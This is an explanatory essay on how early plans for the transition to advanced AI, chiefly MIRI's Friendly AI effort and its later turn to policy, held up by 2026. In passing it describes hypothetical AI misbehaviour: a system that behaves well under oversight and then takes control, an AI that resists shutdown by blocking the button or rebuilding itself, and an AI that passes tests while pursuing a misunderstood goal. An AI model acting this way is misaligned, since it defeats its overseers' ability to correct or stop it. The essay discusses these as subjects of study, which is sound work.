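# How earlier plans for the transition to advanced AI held up against events

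## What the early plans were and how they can be scored

A transition plan is a published proposal for how the world, or a single actor such as a company, should get safely from present AI to AI that exceeds human ability. Researchers, companies and institutes have published such plans since 2000, when no AI system could write a page of sensible prose. Only some of the authors had a laboratory and money to support their proposals. The authors disagreed about who should act (a small research group, a company, the whole field, governments) and about what would go wrong if nobody did. AI has since advanced enough that a reader can compare much of what they expected with what happened.

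### Why people planned for a technology that did not exist

Most of the plans concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people can. Writers define it differently. *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024), which draws on interviews with 17 AI safety experts, describes human-level AI as AI that does practically every cognitive task of economic value more cheaply than a person would. Many of the interviewees found this too simple, because AI improves at different rates on different kinds of task, and a program that beats any human at Go may be useless at everything else. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thought it plausible, at around 40%, that the first systems to automate most human labour would look much stupider than people in some ways and much smarter in others. AGI may therefore have no clear date of arrival,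 which makes old forecasts of it hard to check.

Superintelligence is AI much more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. It could follow soon after AGI, since AI that can do AI research can help build a successor that does the research even better. Some writers expect this loop to carry AI far past human level within months, days or even hours, which they call a hard takeoff. Four of the experts McLean interviewed thought a hard takeoff likely in some form, and one thought it unlikely. This prospect is a large part of the case for planning early. If the dangerous period lasts a few months, governments that start drafting laws and laboratories that start safety research when it begins will finish too late.

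Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Developers train modern systems by rewarding some behaviour and discouraging the rest, rather than writing in goals directly. They then judge a system by how it behaves, so it can pass every test and still have learned something other than what they wanted. In the story McLean heard most often, somebody builds a very capable system that acts on its own and has goals that do not quite match its operator's. The system may behave well while people can still modify it and then take control, because control is useful for almost any goal. Seven interviewees accepted this story to some degree and two rejected it. Some put more weight on misuse, extreme inequality, or people gradually losing their say over their own institutions.

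Race dynamics are the pressure on competing developers or states to spend less on safety so as not to fall behind. A company that holds back a new model for six months of testing bears all the disadvantages of the delay, while everyone benefits from the reduced risk. Its rivals have the same incentives, so none of them will delay alone, even though all of them might prefer that everyone did. David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher among the interviewees, saw this failure to coordinate as the root of the whole problem. He compared it with climate change, where decades of scientific agreement have not led to effective joint action.

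### Seven plans, 2000 to 2023

- 2000 on: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) aims to build Friendly AI, a self-improving AI with humane and stable goals, before anyone else builds AGI.
- 2015 and 2017: researchers sign an open letter after a conference in Puerto Rico, and then the Asilomar principles, to give the field shared aims.
- 2015: OpenAI starts as a non-profit laboratory that means to spread the benefits of AI by working in the open.
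- 2018 on: policy researchers propose to govern AI through compute, the computing power that developers need to train and run it.
- 2018 to 2020: several authors propose norms of cooperation, so that developers need not race.
- 2020: the Windfall Clause would have AI companies promise in advance to share any profits that reach 1 per cent or more of the world's economic output.
- 2023: OpenAI gives itself four years to solve superalignment, the alignment of superintelligence, with AI doing much of the research.

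Friendly AI and superalignment relied on research, since both needed a technical solution before the danger arrived. The other five plans depended more on what companies, scientists and governments would agree to do. When McLean asked experts between March 2023 and February 2024 how the AI safety community might prevent a disaster, they named both kinds of measures. They suggested technical solutions and a basic science of AI, as well as sensible regulation and a safer culture among AI researchers.

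They agreed much less about the past. Some thought the community had relied too much on theoretical argument, some that it had ignored policy for too long, and some that it had contributed to the race by supporting the leading AGI companies. (McLean could not get an interview with anyone at MIRI, the target of several complaints, so its side is missing.) Part of this disagreement is about facts, and part probably comes from critics judging the same plan by different criteria, such as whether anyone followed it, whether it rested on a mistake, and whether it did harm.

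### Load-bearing assumptions

Every plan makes many assumptions about the future, most of which hardly matter. An assumption is load-bearing if its failure would force the planner to change or drop the plan. The term comes from Dewar's 2002 book *Assumption-Based Planning*, which covers a method that began in military planning. His example is a plan for two people to have dinner on a restaurant patio. The assumption that the other person is free on Friday is load-bearing because the dinner can't happen without them.

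Dewar distinguishes between how much of a plan rests on an assumption (whether it is load-bearing) and how likely the assumption is to fail (whether it is vulnerable). The assumption that a dinner guest has the evening free is always load-bearing, but it is more vulnerable for a first date than for a spouse's birthday. Surprises come from assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable, and the worst of these are the ones nobody has noticed making. A host who never thinks to ask may book a seafood restaurant for someone who is allergic to seafood. Professional planners also overlook their assumptions. In late 2000, Dewar's team told the head of planning at a manufacturing company that its plans seemed to depend on the economic boom continuing. He was taken aback, but after some thought he agreed that the company should think through a downturn. The market turned before the company had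 finished.

Many AI plans left unstated the assumptions they depended on, so a reader has to work them out by asking what would have to be false for the plan to be pointless. This takes care, because a reader who knows how events turned out will easily find the assumption that failed and overlook several that held.

### Four questions to ask of a plan

1. Did anyone carry it out? This is a question about uptake, that is, whether anyone with the power to act adopted the proposal. The answer is often "in part", because an organisation can take over a plan's name or its cheapest component and leave the rest.

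2. Did its assumptions hold? Some of them concern the world at large, such as how fast AI would improve, and a reader can check those even if nobody ever adopted the plan. Others concern what would follow from adoption. If nobody adopted the plan, these neither held nor failed, because nobody tested them.

3. Did it have the intended effect? Answering this takes a counterfactual, a judgement of what would have happened if nobody had made or followed the plan. It is usually the hardest of the four. Dewar ran into a version of it with his own method, and conceded that one can hardly count directly the surprises that it had prevented. A plan can also have an effect opposite to the one its authors wanted.

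4. Was it reasonable on what people knew at the time? A good decision can turn out badly, and a careless one can turn out well. What counts here is the evidence within the authors' reach and how they handled their doubts. Dewar's method offers some concrete things to look for. Did the authors name a signpost, an event that would tell them an assumption had broken? Did they take shaping actions, which make an assumption more likely to hold, as when the host phones ahead to reserve the table? Did they hedge against its failure, as when he arranges to borrow a neighbour's car in case his own breaks down?

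The answers can differ for a single plan, as an invented case shows. In 2005 the harbourmaster of a small port predicts that much larger ships will start calling in about 2015. He proposes that the town deepen its channel by 2014 and that the shipping lines agree to take local pilots aboard. The council pays for the dredging, which starts on time. The large ships arrive in 2010, when only half the channel is deep enough, and the lines refuse the pilots. Over the next five years no ship runs aground.

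The council carried out its half of the plan, but the shipping lines did not carry out theirs. The plan depended on two assumptions, the date and the lines' consent, and both turned out false. The harbour had no accidents, as intended, but ships were already coming in safely over the shallow half without pilots, so the plan probably deserves little of the credit. Whether the plan was reasonable depends on a fact not given in the story. The harbourmaster judged well if no shipyard in 2005 had orders to deliver such ships before 2014, but badly if a public order book listed deliveries for 2010 and he never looked, even if the rest of the story stayed the same.

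Suppose the council had turned him down in 2005. The answer to the first question would then be no, and his date would still be wrong. But nobody would have asked the shipping lines about pilots, so that assumption would be untested, and a critic would have no evidence for counting it among the plan's errors.

### Where AI stands in December 2026

Nearly every plan guessed how fast AI would advance and who would be in front, so the second question has to be judged against the present state of the field. A common measure of progress is the time horizon. The nonprofit evaluator METR, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, estimates how long skilled people need for a set of mostly software tasks, then works out the task length at which a given model succeeds half the time. (The figure measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the model can run on its own.) *Measuring AI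 Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure and put the best models of March 2025 at about 50 minutes, with a doubling roughly every seven months. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements and added much longer tasks. Recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), and the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

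Those tasks have answers that a computer or an examiner can check. Models do worse where success is a matter of judgement. Faisal reports that METR also asked models to design AI evaluations for its own staff to use. The staff found none of the designs good enough, although the newest models came closer than those of a year before. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates based on METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google had published on their own employees' use of AI. At a success rate of 80%, the estimates were 33 and 41 times longer than the task lengths inside the two companies. The gap is a good reason not to apply METR's task lengths to office work in general, but it does not cast doubt on how fast they have risen for well-specified tasks.

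By Anthropic's own count in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, its model Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Claude models did the rating, and counted Claude as leading a task if it did most of the work from a general instruction while people supervised. Claude did none of the measured work without human involvement, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). METR estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times, and METR's guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the speed-up.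 Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

Two American models, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, top the capabilities index of the research group Epoch AI. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested both of them and four other models on real tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. By McLean's test, then, AGI, the event these plans were meant for, has not yet arrived. But it may be close. Lifland and colleagues expect that in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows the work, AI will be good enough that a company would choose it over a team of the world's best human researchers.

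## The plan to build Friendly AI before anyone else built AGI

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000, under the name Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to speed up the development of AI. He expected a mind more intelligent than ours to be more moral too, so he saw no reason to delay building one. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates his change of mind to between 2000 and 2003, when he realised that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality.

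*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky 2001) described the design of a benevolent AI while the institute still wanted AI soon. From about 2003, the institute put safety first. It planned to work out how to build a Friendly AI and have it running before anyone else built AGI.

### Why a small group should do it

Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) gave the standard statement of two ideas behind the plan. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so an AI could be brilliant and want only to make paperclips. The second, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on and gathering resources. The paperclip maker could harm people without hating them, because it would have a use for the matter and energy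 they live on. Muehlhauser and Helm warned that if such an AI could also improve itself, it might become too powerful for people to stop.

MIRI thought that a near miss could be as bad as a complete failure. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* records an argument between critics and Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director from 2011 to 2015. He gave the example of an AI whose goals include everything people value except consciousness. The resulting world would have no value, rather than 99% of the value of a good one, because nobody in it would feel anything.

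MIRI also did not expect a developer to be able to build the AI first and make it safe afterwards. When an AI rewrites its own code, a mistake in the part that holds its goals can pass into every later version. A mistaken belief, such as that things fall upwards, tends to come to light because it makes the AI fail at its tasks, but an AI can pursue a mistaken goal without such failures. Yudkowsky therefore expected that defining the goal would be about 10% of the work. The other 90% would be building the rest of the system rigorously enough for the goal to survive self-improvement.

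Almost nobody else was working on Friendly AI. MIRI (2014) estimated that the world still had perhaps fewer than five full-time Friendly AI researchers. In a 2013 discussion on the website LessWrong, *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?*, Yudkowsky gave the small number of people working on the problem as one reason for optimism, because an extra person makes more difference when there are few others.

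The high stakes were supposed to justify the plan despite its long odds. In MIRI's *Friendly AI Research as Effective Altruism* (2013), Muehlhauser imagined a probe leaving for distant solar systems just before the expansion of the universe puts them out of reach. Nothing on Earth would matter there unless it affected the probe's contents. If superintelligence is going to decide the far future, its goals play the same role as those contents. Muehlhauser thought the weak point of the argument was the step from "AI will decide the future" to "Friendly AI research is the best way to improve AI".

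### What the AI was supposed to do

Yudkowsky did not want the programmers of a Friendly AI to write their own morality into it. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed a different objective, known as CEV. The AI would start from what living people want and work out what they would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. For example, a patient who asks for a drug, unaware that it will make her worse, would ask for a different one if she knew more. The AI would then look for wishes on which these improved versions of humanity agreed, and act on those.

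Yudkowsky presented CEV as provisional. He joked that the May 2004 text should stay current until late June, when he planned to have an unexpected insight, then added that the insight had taken two days. Critics most doubted the last step, in which people's wishes would converge. One commenter on Muehlhauser's *AI Risk and Opportunity* (2012) called this a bold prediction, since small initial differences in a chaotic system lead to very different results. By 2013 Yudkowsky had set CEV aside as too difficult to work on yet.

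Between about 2014 and 2016 (recollections of the date differ), MIRI's leaders adopted a less ambitious goal. They had aimed to build what they called a Sovereign, an AI that would run the long-term future, as a CEV system would. They now aimed to build a task AGI, which would do one limited job and let its operators correct it or switch it off. The job would be a pivotal act, a single intervention large enough to end the immediate danger. For example, it might prevent anyone else from building a hostile superintelligence, or it might copy researchers' minds onto fast computers so that they could finish the theory in time. People could then take their time deciding the long-term future.

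This version no longer required a theory of what humanity would want on reflection, but somebody still had to get an aligned AGI before anyone got a misaligned one, and use it in a way that changed the world for everyone.

### How literally MIRI meant it

People who knew MIRI disagree about whether it intended to build Friendly AI itself. The mission statement it adopted in early 2013 lists research, raising awareness, giving advice, and a fourth purpose: "as necessary, implement a smarter-than-human intelligence with humane, stable goals". Muehlhauser explained in the same 2013 essay that the wording was a compromise. Yudkowsky usually spoke of MIRI, or a substitute for it, as the builder. Muehlhauser hoped MIRI would never need to build it, and noted that few people gave a non-profit much chance of being first.

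Yudkowsky's statements differ on whether the institute had to build Friendly AI itself. In a 2011 video he said that someone had to build one and that the institute was that someone. In the LessWrong discussion he said the most obvious form of success was actually constructing one. He called it very dangerous to run the organisation on any other basis, because people who only lecture others never face the hardest problems. But a few months later he told his critics that the work did not have to happen "in MIRI's basement" and could be done by any project that had taken safety far more seriously than existing ones did, from the ground up. Rob Bensinger, who handled MIRI's communications, later said that MIRI was not an AGI shop.

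Most likely, Yudkowsky really intended to build Friendly AI, while Muehlhauser saw building it as a fallback he was reluctant to use. MIRI never had anything like an engineering schedule for it, but from 2013 it did have a programme of mathematics. MIRI (2013) announced the shift to mathematics, and Muehlhauser gave several reasons for it, including that other groups had taken over the community-building and that technical problems attracted stronger thinkers.

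One of those problems was the Löbian obstacle. A self-modifying AI would try to prove that its successor reasons correctly. But a theorem by the logician Martin Löb implies that a consistent formal system that can handle arithmetic cannot prove that everything it proves is true. So each successor would have to use a weaker system than its maker. Many outsiders thought this was MIRI's main worry, which frustrated Yudkowsky. He thought the problem might turn out to be irrelevant to real AI, but valued it because it was precise enough for other mathematicians to start working on.

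Another problem was the shutdown button. Yudkowsky wanted a description of an agent that pursues its goal intelligently and still lets people turn it off. An AI that wants to stack red blocks as high as possible can't stack any while it is off, so if it sees a hand moving towards the button, it has a reason to block the hand. Wiring the computer to stop when someone presses the button doesn't solve this, because a capable AI could build itself a new computer without the wiring.

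### The October 2013 conversation

On 27 October 2013 Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser spent much of a day arguing with three sceptics: Holden Karnofsky, who helped to run the charity evaluator GiveWell; Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science at Stanford; and Dario Amodei, a biophysicist at Stanford who later co-founded Anthropic. The edited 62-page transcript shows what each side expected AI to be like more clearly than any other document from the period. All five approved MIRI's summary of the disagreements (2014).

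Steinhardt thought that logic-based methods were unlikely to scale up to human-level AI, and that statistical methods, which learn from data, could be very robust. Muehlhauser also did not expect logic to produce AGI first. He said the fastest route was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms", and saw this as a reason to develop a different architecture, as engineers do for autopilots because they need guarantees. Yudkowsky thought that neural networks had lost out. When Steinhardt told him they were "the hottest thing around", Yudkowsky answered that the newer kind was different because its builders looked inside to see what categories the network was forming.

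Amodei asked how deep into a system the need for safety went. He supposed that within 10 or 20 years Google would build a neural network that could see about as well as the human visual cortex, and asked whether plugging it into a Friendly AI would be unsafe. Yudkowsky was fairly relaxed about this, and would accept a learned module as long as it only formed beliefs and did not choose actions or rewrite the AI. But he thought that someone who had already built a powerful AI from such modules could probably not add Friendliness to it afterward, though they might be able to salvage the parts.

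Steinhardt and Yudkowsky argued longest about testing. Steinhardt believed that statistics could give real assurance about a complex system's behaviour. Yudkowsky trusted a statistical guarantee only for cases drawn from the same source as the tests. If someone draws a thousand good items at random from a barrel, the next one will probably be good too, but tests of a weak AI are not a random sample of what it will do once it is superintelligent. He gave the example of an AI that makes people smile. While it is weak, it can get smiles only by making people happy, so it passes 10,000 tests. Once it is strong enough, it covers everything with tiny smiling faces. Its goal was the same throughout, but its programmers had misunderstood it.

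Steinhardt and Amodei thought this AI sounded absurdly badly made. Steinhardt said an AI could not have reached human level without already coping with a great many changes in its surroundings. Amodei added that AIs with serious flaws might well fail before they could threaten anyone, so that working and being safe would go together. Yudkowsky agreed that a safe AI has to work, but not that a working AI has to be safe. The smile example also shows why evidence of competence did not reassure him, since the AI in it makes no mistake about the world.

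Amodei eventually suggested that everything depended on how hard it would be to read an AI's internals. Yudkowsky agreed that if Friendly AI proved much easier than he expected, the reason would be that those internals were easy to read. He did not expect this, because researchers look for an algorithm that works before they try to understand it, and if it is hard to understand, they use it anyway.

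Steinhardt expected commercial pressure to help with teaching an AI what people value. Companies would want AI to pursue goals too complicated to write down, so they would have to develop ways for it to learn those goals from people. Researchers could already infer some of a driver's preferences about road surfaces by watching them drive. When Yudkowsky asked who was working on the general problem, Steinhardt did not know of anyone, and Yudkowsky predicted that this would still be true in 30 years. Yudkowsky also doubted that an AI would pick up the right concept of what people value by itself, because to predict people it would have to learn everything that makes them say yes, including every way of fooling them.

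### Objections and replies

In 2012 Karnofsky published a critique of MIRI, asking why it had not considered "tool AI". An AGI of this kind might display plans and leave people to carry them out, much as Google Maps shows a route that the driver is free to ignore. Karnofsky said in 2013 that he had never offered this as a safe design. He had objected that MIRI should have examined the possibility because people build most software this way.

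Yudkowsky replied that a tool AI would already be planning towards goals, and that people would follow its plans without understanding them. Asked to design a factory that makes a malaria cure, it might include a small AI in the blueprint and label it as a part that improves efficiency. Amodei objected that the system could also print its predictions, which would look very different if the plan let an extra AI loose. Yudkowsky conceded that this might catch the problem, unless somebody had stopped the system from predicting more than a year ahead as a safety measure. The exchange made tool AI look risky but did not rule it out. Karnofsky thought the chance of solving Friendly AI without such a tool was "basically zero".

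Joshua Fox and Kaj Sotala argued in January 2013 that a team willing to use imperfect, heuristic methods would reach AGI well before one that waited for a complete theory. A researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had already written in the comments on *AI Risk and Opportunity* that Friendly AI was unlikely to be ready in time and that he preferred to explore several less ambitious routes. Muehlhauser thought it reasonable to ask how a non-profit could finish first. Yudkowsky said he did not think in those terms and simply tried to pull resources towards the problem.

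Karnofsky wanted MIRI to turn the problem into an academic field on the scale of string theory. Yudkowsky could not imagine a world where everyone knew how to build a Friendly AI but nobody had known how to build an AGI five years earlier. Muehlhauser also worried that knowledge about Friendly AI could help somebody build an AI that was not Friendly. This is a serious objection to an open field, but it is not a reason to expect a small group to work faster.

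Carl Shulman, a MIRI research fellow, doubted that people would have to do all the work. In the LessWrong discussion, he argued that if 10 to 50 people could solve AI safety and build AGI within 50 years, then a few hundred AIs of roughly human ability, running 1,200 times faster, could do it in under a month. He said people could restrain such AIs, test copies of them and check their results. According to MIRI's summary, Yudkowsky answered a similar suggestion from Karnofsky by saying that there might be too little time left once AI was good enough to help, and that it was unclear whether anyone could make an AI that was both very helpful and safe. Wei Dai, a programmer who took part in many of these debates, added that early AIs would probably be better at improving AI than at the philosophy a Friendly AI needed.

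Dai's main objection, in *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame* (2013), was that the design of a Friendly AI would rest on many philosophical assumptions, some of which would then govern the world forever, even though philosophers have fully settled almost no important problem. Shulman had said that a small team could hold itself to very high standards of proof and abandon any design it could not show to be safe. Dai asked how any team could meet such standards in philosophy, given its record. He was less worried that Yudkowsky would fail than that Yudkowsky would reach wrong answers and believe they were right.

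Yudkowsky replied that hard philosophical questions have short answers once somebody clears up the confusion, and that the philosophers who had failed at them worked so differently from him that their record was weak evidence about his own chances. Dai was not persuaded, because a short answer can be hard to find and harder to verify. Dai's argument was stronger, because a rule to stop on finding a mistake does not help a team that cannot recognise its own mistakes.

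Paul Christiano, who was working with MIRI on logic at the time, thought that both of them exaggerated the need for philosophy. He argued that developers could aim for an AI that left people in control and able to go on making choices, or one that did what they would have wanted after longer thought. Dai answered that careful developers would fall behind those who did not wait. The argument had moved from what an AI needs to how much care competition would allow, which neither man could settle by reasoning alone.

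By 2017 critics could also judge several years of MIRI's research. Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, assessed what MIRI called highly reliable agent design, the attempt to give a complete and principled account of how an AI should reason and decide. He gave it about a 10% chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI, even if the research matured. He thought advanced AI would probably resemble existing machine learning, which such theories described poorly, and few AI researchers had been persuaded by the approach. Dewey thought it more promising to train AI to reason in ways that people approve of. In his view the training would not have to be perfect, because an AI with even a vague model of people could predict that they would object to being killed.

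Nate Soares, who had succeeded Muehlhauser at MIRI, defended basic theory as the way to find out which tools suit a problem. He compared early design mistakes in AI to a 1970s decision about how the programming language C marks the end of a piece of text, which still causes security holes. Dewey nevertheless supported some funding for the work, partly because so few others would do it.

### What the plan depended on

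MIRI's plan rested on nine load-bearing assumptions, some of which its authors stated and some of which only its critics brought out.

1. An AI built without special care would have goals that conflict with human interests, and greater intelligence would not correct them.
2. AI would improve itself so quickly after reaching human level that people would get little warning and no second attempt.
3. Nobody could make a powerful AI safe by training it, testing it or adding safeguards once it existed.
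4. Researchers could work out the theory before they knew what AGI would look like, and the theory would apply to the AI that somebody eventually built.
5. MIRI, or a careful project that used its results, could have a working AI before less careful developers had theirs.
6. Universities, companies and governments would not take up the problem seriously in time.
7. AI that fell short of superintelligence could not do most of the safety research, or could not do it safely.
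8. The builders could tell whether their solution was correct before they switched the AI on.
9. The AI's assignment would be enough to secure the future. For CEV, this meant that people's improved wishes would largely agree. For task AGI, it meant that one limited act could end the danger.

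## Why MIRI gave up building aligned AI first

After turning to mathematics in 2013, MIRI changed course twice. In 2017 it began an engineering programme to find a different way of building AI. In January 2024, three years after losing hope in that programme, it made policy and public communication its main work. MIRI considers AI at least as dangerous as it did in 2013, but it no longer expects anyone to learn how to build a safe superintelligence before somebody builds an unsafe one.

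### A search for new foundations, 2017 to 2020

Developers make nearly all modern AI by gradient descent. A computer starts with a network of random numbers, measures how wrong its answers are, and adjusts each number in the direction that makes the answers less wrong. After enough repetitions the network works, but nobody needs to understand how, and MIRI distrusted the method for that reason. In MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), Soares compared it to evolution, which selected our ancestors for passing on their genes but produced people who play video games and use birth control. He feared that gradient descent could likewise produce AI that pursues something other than what it was trained for.

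MIRI announced in 2017 that it would try new lines of research alongside its mathematics. The most ambitious was to replace gradient descent with a new method of optimisation (a computer's search for whatever scores best on some measure) that people could understand and aim at a chosen goal. It had to be as widely applicable as gradient descent, but it could be slower and harder to use. Soares did not expect it to recognise pictures of cats any time soon. Much of the work was programming, so MIRI could now use software engineers, whereas before it had needed an unusual kind of mathematician.

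Soares called the purpose of this work deconfusion, by which he meant learning to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. The best mathematicians of 1700 were confused about infinity in ways he could avoid at 20, because others had since worked out the concepts. He thought researchers were still confused about what it means to aim an AI at something. By this time MIRI usually wrote as if others would build AGI, and it hoped to clear up the confusion soon enough to pass its understanding on to them.

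MIRI also decided in 2018 to keep most of its results private unless it had a specific reason to release them. It worried that an insight into how to aim an AI might also help somebody build a more powerful one, and Soares used two comparisons to show why it is hard to predict which insights would. In interval arithmetic, a computer carries an upper and a lower bound through a calculation to show how large the error could be. This doesn't make the calculation faster, so a safety result of that kind would be harmless to publish. Probability theory cannot recognise a cat by itself, but researchers relied on it to discover machine learning methods that can, so a safety result of that kind could be risky to publish.

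Soares also had practical reasons for secrecy. Researchers had been shying away from ideas they might later have to suppress, and they reported thinking more freely in private. He admitted that secrecy would make it harder to recruit, get outside criticism and show donors what they were paying for.

In December 2020 MIRI reported that the programme had "largely failed", meaning that neither Soares nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. Soares did not know whether the cause was MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. He was more certain that the work had gone too slowly, given how near AGI might be. Some of the staff left, and others tried to salvage parts of the research.

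MIRI probably did not give up for lack of money. According to MIRI (2025), the organization spent $7.7 million in 2020, more than in any other year between 2019 and 2024, and its team was at its largest. But MIRI had kept the technical details private, so outsiders had little basis for judging which of Soares's three explanations was right, or whether a different team could have done better.

### From regrouping to a public campaign

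For the next two years MIRI had no main plan. It continued some research on a smaller scale, debated with others in the field and wrote up its background views, which were bleak. In late 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that he saw no way out "through hard work alone", and that people could only prepare for a miracle he had not foreseen. On 1 April 2022 he announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". The post was ostensibly a joke, as Kraus noted in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025), but it opened by claiming that "humanity isn't going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard".

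Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, set out its strategy in January 2024. MIRI would now work mainly for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Public communication would support that work, and research would be a lower priority. Bourgon thought such policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but every other plan he knew of looked worse to him.

He gave three reasons for the change. Technical progress had been slow, at MIRI and everywhere else. AI had also become more capable than some of the staff expected. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made it more plausible to them that somebody could reach dangerous AGI with few or no new algorithms. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, their median forecast put AGI nine years away.

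The third reason was that people had listened to warnings about AI. An article by Yudkowsky calling for a shutdown was the most visited page on *TIME*'s website for a week. The heads of DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, opened a Senate forum by asking the guests how likely they thought a doomsday was.

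Slow progress alone explains why MIRI stopped trying to replace gradient descent, because MIRI had lost hope in that work two years before ChatGPT came out. The warmer public reception explains what MIRI did next. Without that reception, MIRI would have had good reason to abandon its research but nothing better to do, which was roughly its position in 2021 and 2022.

Bourgon printed a dissent from the new priorities by his colleague Lisa Thiergart. She accepted a short-term push for regulation but thought that MIRI's real advantage was in research. She wanted to offer technical arguments, ideally backed by experiments, to government science advisers, regulators and decision-makers at AI companies, whereas MIRI planned to put philosophical arguments to the public. She also expected persuading the companies to achieve more over the following one to three years than new laws would.

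Some readers thought MIRI was giving up too early. One commenter guessed that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, which is weak evidence that the problem is out of reach. The commenter pointed out that physicists spent decades looking for the ether before Einstein developed a theory that didn't need it. Another commenter worried that if MIRI based its message on alignment being hard, and the next few years brought real or apparent progress, nobody would listen to MIRI about anything else. A reader commenting on MIRI's June 2024 newsletter asked why an organisation that wanted a pause would not pay for the research that the pause was meant to allow.

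MIRI still funds a little alignment research, but Soares and Yudkowsky had concluded that people at today's level of intelligence should not attempt alignment at all. They wanted humanity to enhance its intelligence first, for example by copying minds onto computers, and leave the problem to the smarter people who resulted. On that view, more research by the existing staff was not a good use of a pause in AI development.

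The new strategy led to a bestseller, Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), and a draft treaty. But MIRI's first fundraiser in six years, held at the end of 2025, raised just over $1.8 million of its $6 million target.

The message had not changed by 2026. MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) describes its work since the pivot as informing policymakers and the public about the risks and the need for a global halt. In November MIRI launched an advertising campaign, with a video intended for cinemas. In *rcc's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user complained that the video never explains why superintelligence would lead to extinction. Soares, now MIRI's president, thinks it more likely than not that humanity has less than ten years left, according to Gioino's *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* (2026).

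### How the assumptions fared

MIRI's plan needed enough time to develop a theory, and a theory that fit the AI somebody eventually built. So far it has had neither. Companies built today's systems by scaling up gradient descent, and Soares himself said that machine-learning researchers were not using MIRI's results. Events also went against the idea that AGI would have to wait for new theory, though MIRI's leaders had never quite claimed this. In 2013 Muehlhauser expected AGI to be a kluge of machine learning, and in 2018 Soares wrote that evolution had produced general intelligence without any understanding of it. Somebody could still switch to better-understood foundations before AGI arrives, but MIRI is no longer counting on it.

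The assumption that a small group could lead has failed, because training a leading model now costs far more than MIRI has ever had. MIRI had also allowed for a larger, careful project that would use MIRI's results. Anthropic arguably fits part of that description, since people worried about safety founded it and its models are among the best. But it builds them by gradient descent, as its rivals do, and it did not wait for a theory of alignment before starting.

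Whether the rest of the world would have taken up the problem in time without MIRI is disputed. MIRI counted only a handful of researchers in 2014. The 2026 essay *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* estimates that people have since brought the total work on AI safety to between 3,600 and 27,000 person-years. MIRI also points to calls for a possible slowdown from the heads of AI companies and more than a thousand of their employees. So MIRI was wrong if it expected universities and companies to go on ignoring the subject. But MIRI had spent two decades trying to get their attention, so their interest is poor evidence of what they would have done without it, and it remains to be seen whether they have started in time.

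MIRI also expected AI to improve itself very rapidly, leaving no chance for a second attempt. Progress so far has been gradual enough for developers to correct many mistakes, but MIRI's assumption concerned what happens after AI reaches human level, so it remains untested. The hardest part of the claim that AI short of superintelligence could not do the safety research is also untested. AI already does a good deal of research at Anthropic under supervision, but this does not show that it could be trusted to work out alignment. Nobody has built a Friendly AI, so it is unknown whether its builders could have checked their solution in advance, or whether its assignment would have secured the future.

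MIRI's case for danger depends most on the two remaining assumptions: that AI will have harmful goals unless somebody takes special care, and that nobody can add safety to a powerful system by training and testing it.

### The 2026 argument over how hard alignment is

Some researchers have become much less worried. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his job in AI safety in December 2025 because he thought current methods would be enough, and saw "no point" in more speculative work. A month later David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even with no further progress on alignment. Both cases come from Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*.

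One of their reasons is that language models begin by learning from a vast amount of human writing, so they pick up a good deal about what people care about before their developers start rewarding particular behaviour. A system that learns only by trial and error, as the Go program AlphaGo Zero did, has no obvious way to learn this. Yudkowsky doubted in 2013 that an AI would arrive at the right concept of what people value by itself. That looks too pessimistic, although a model can understand what people value without reliably acting on it.

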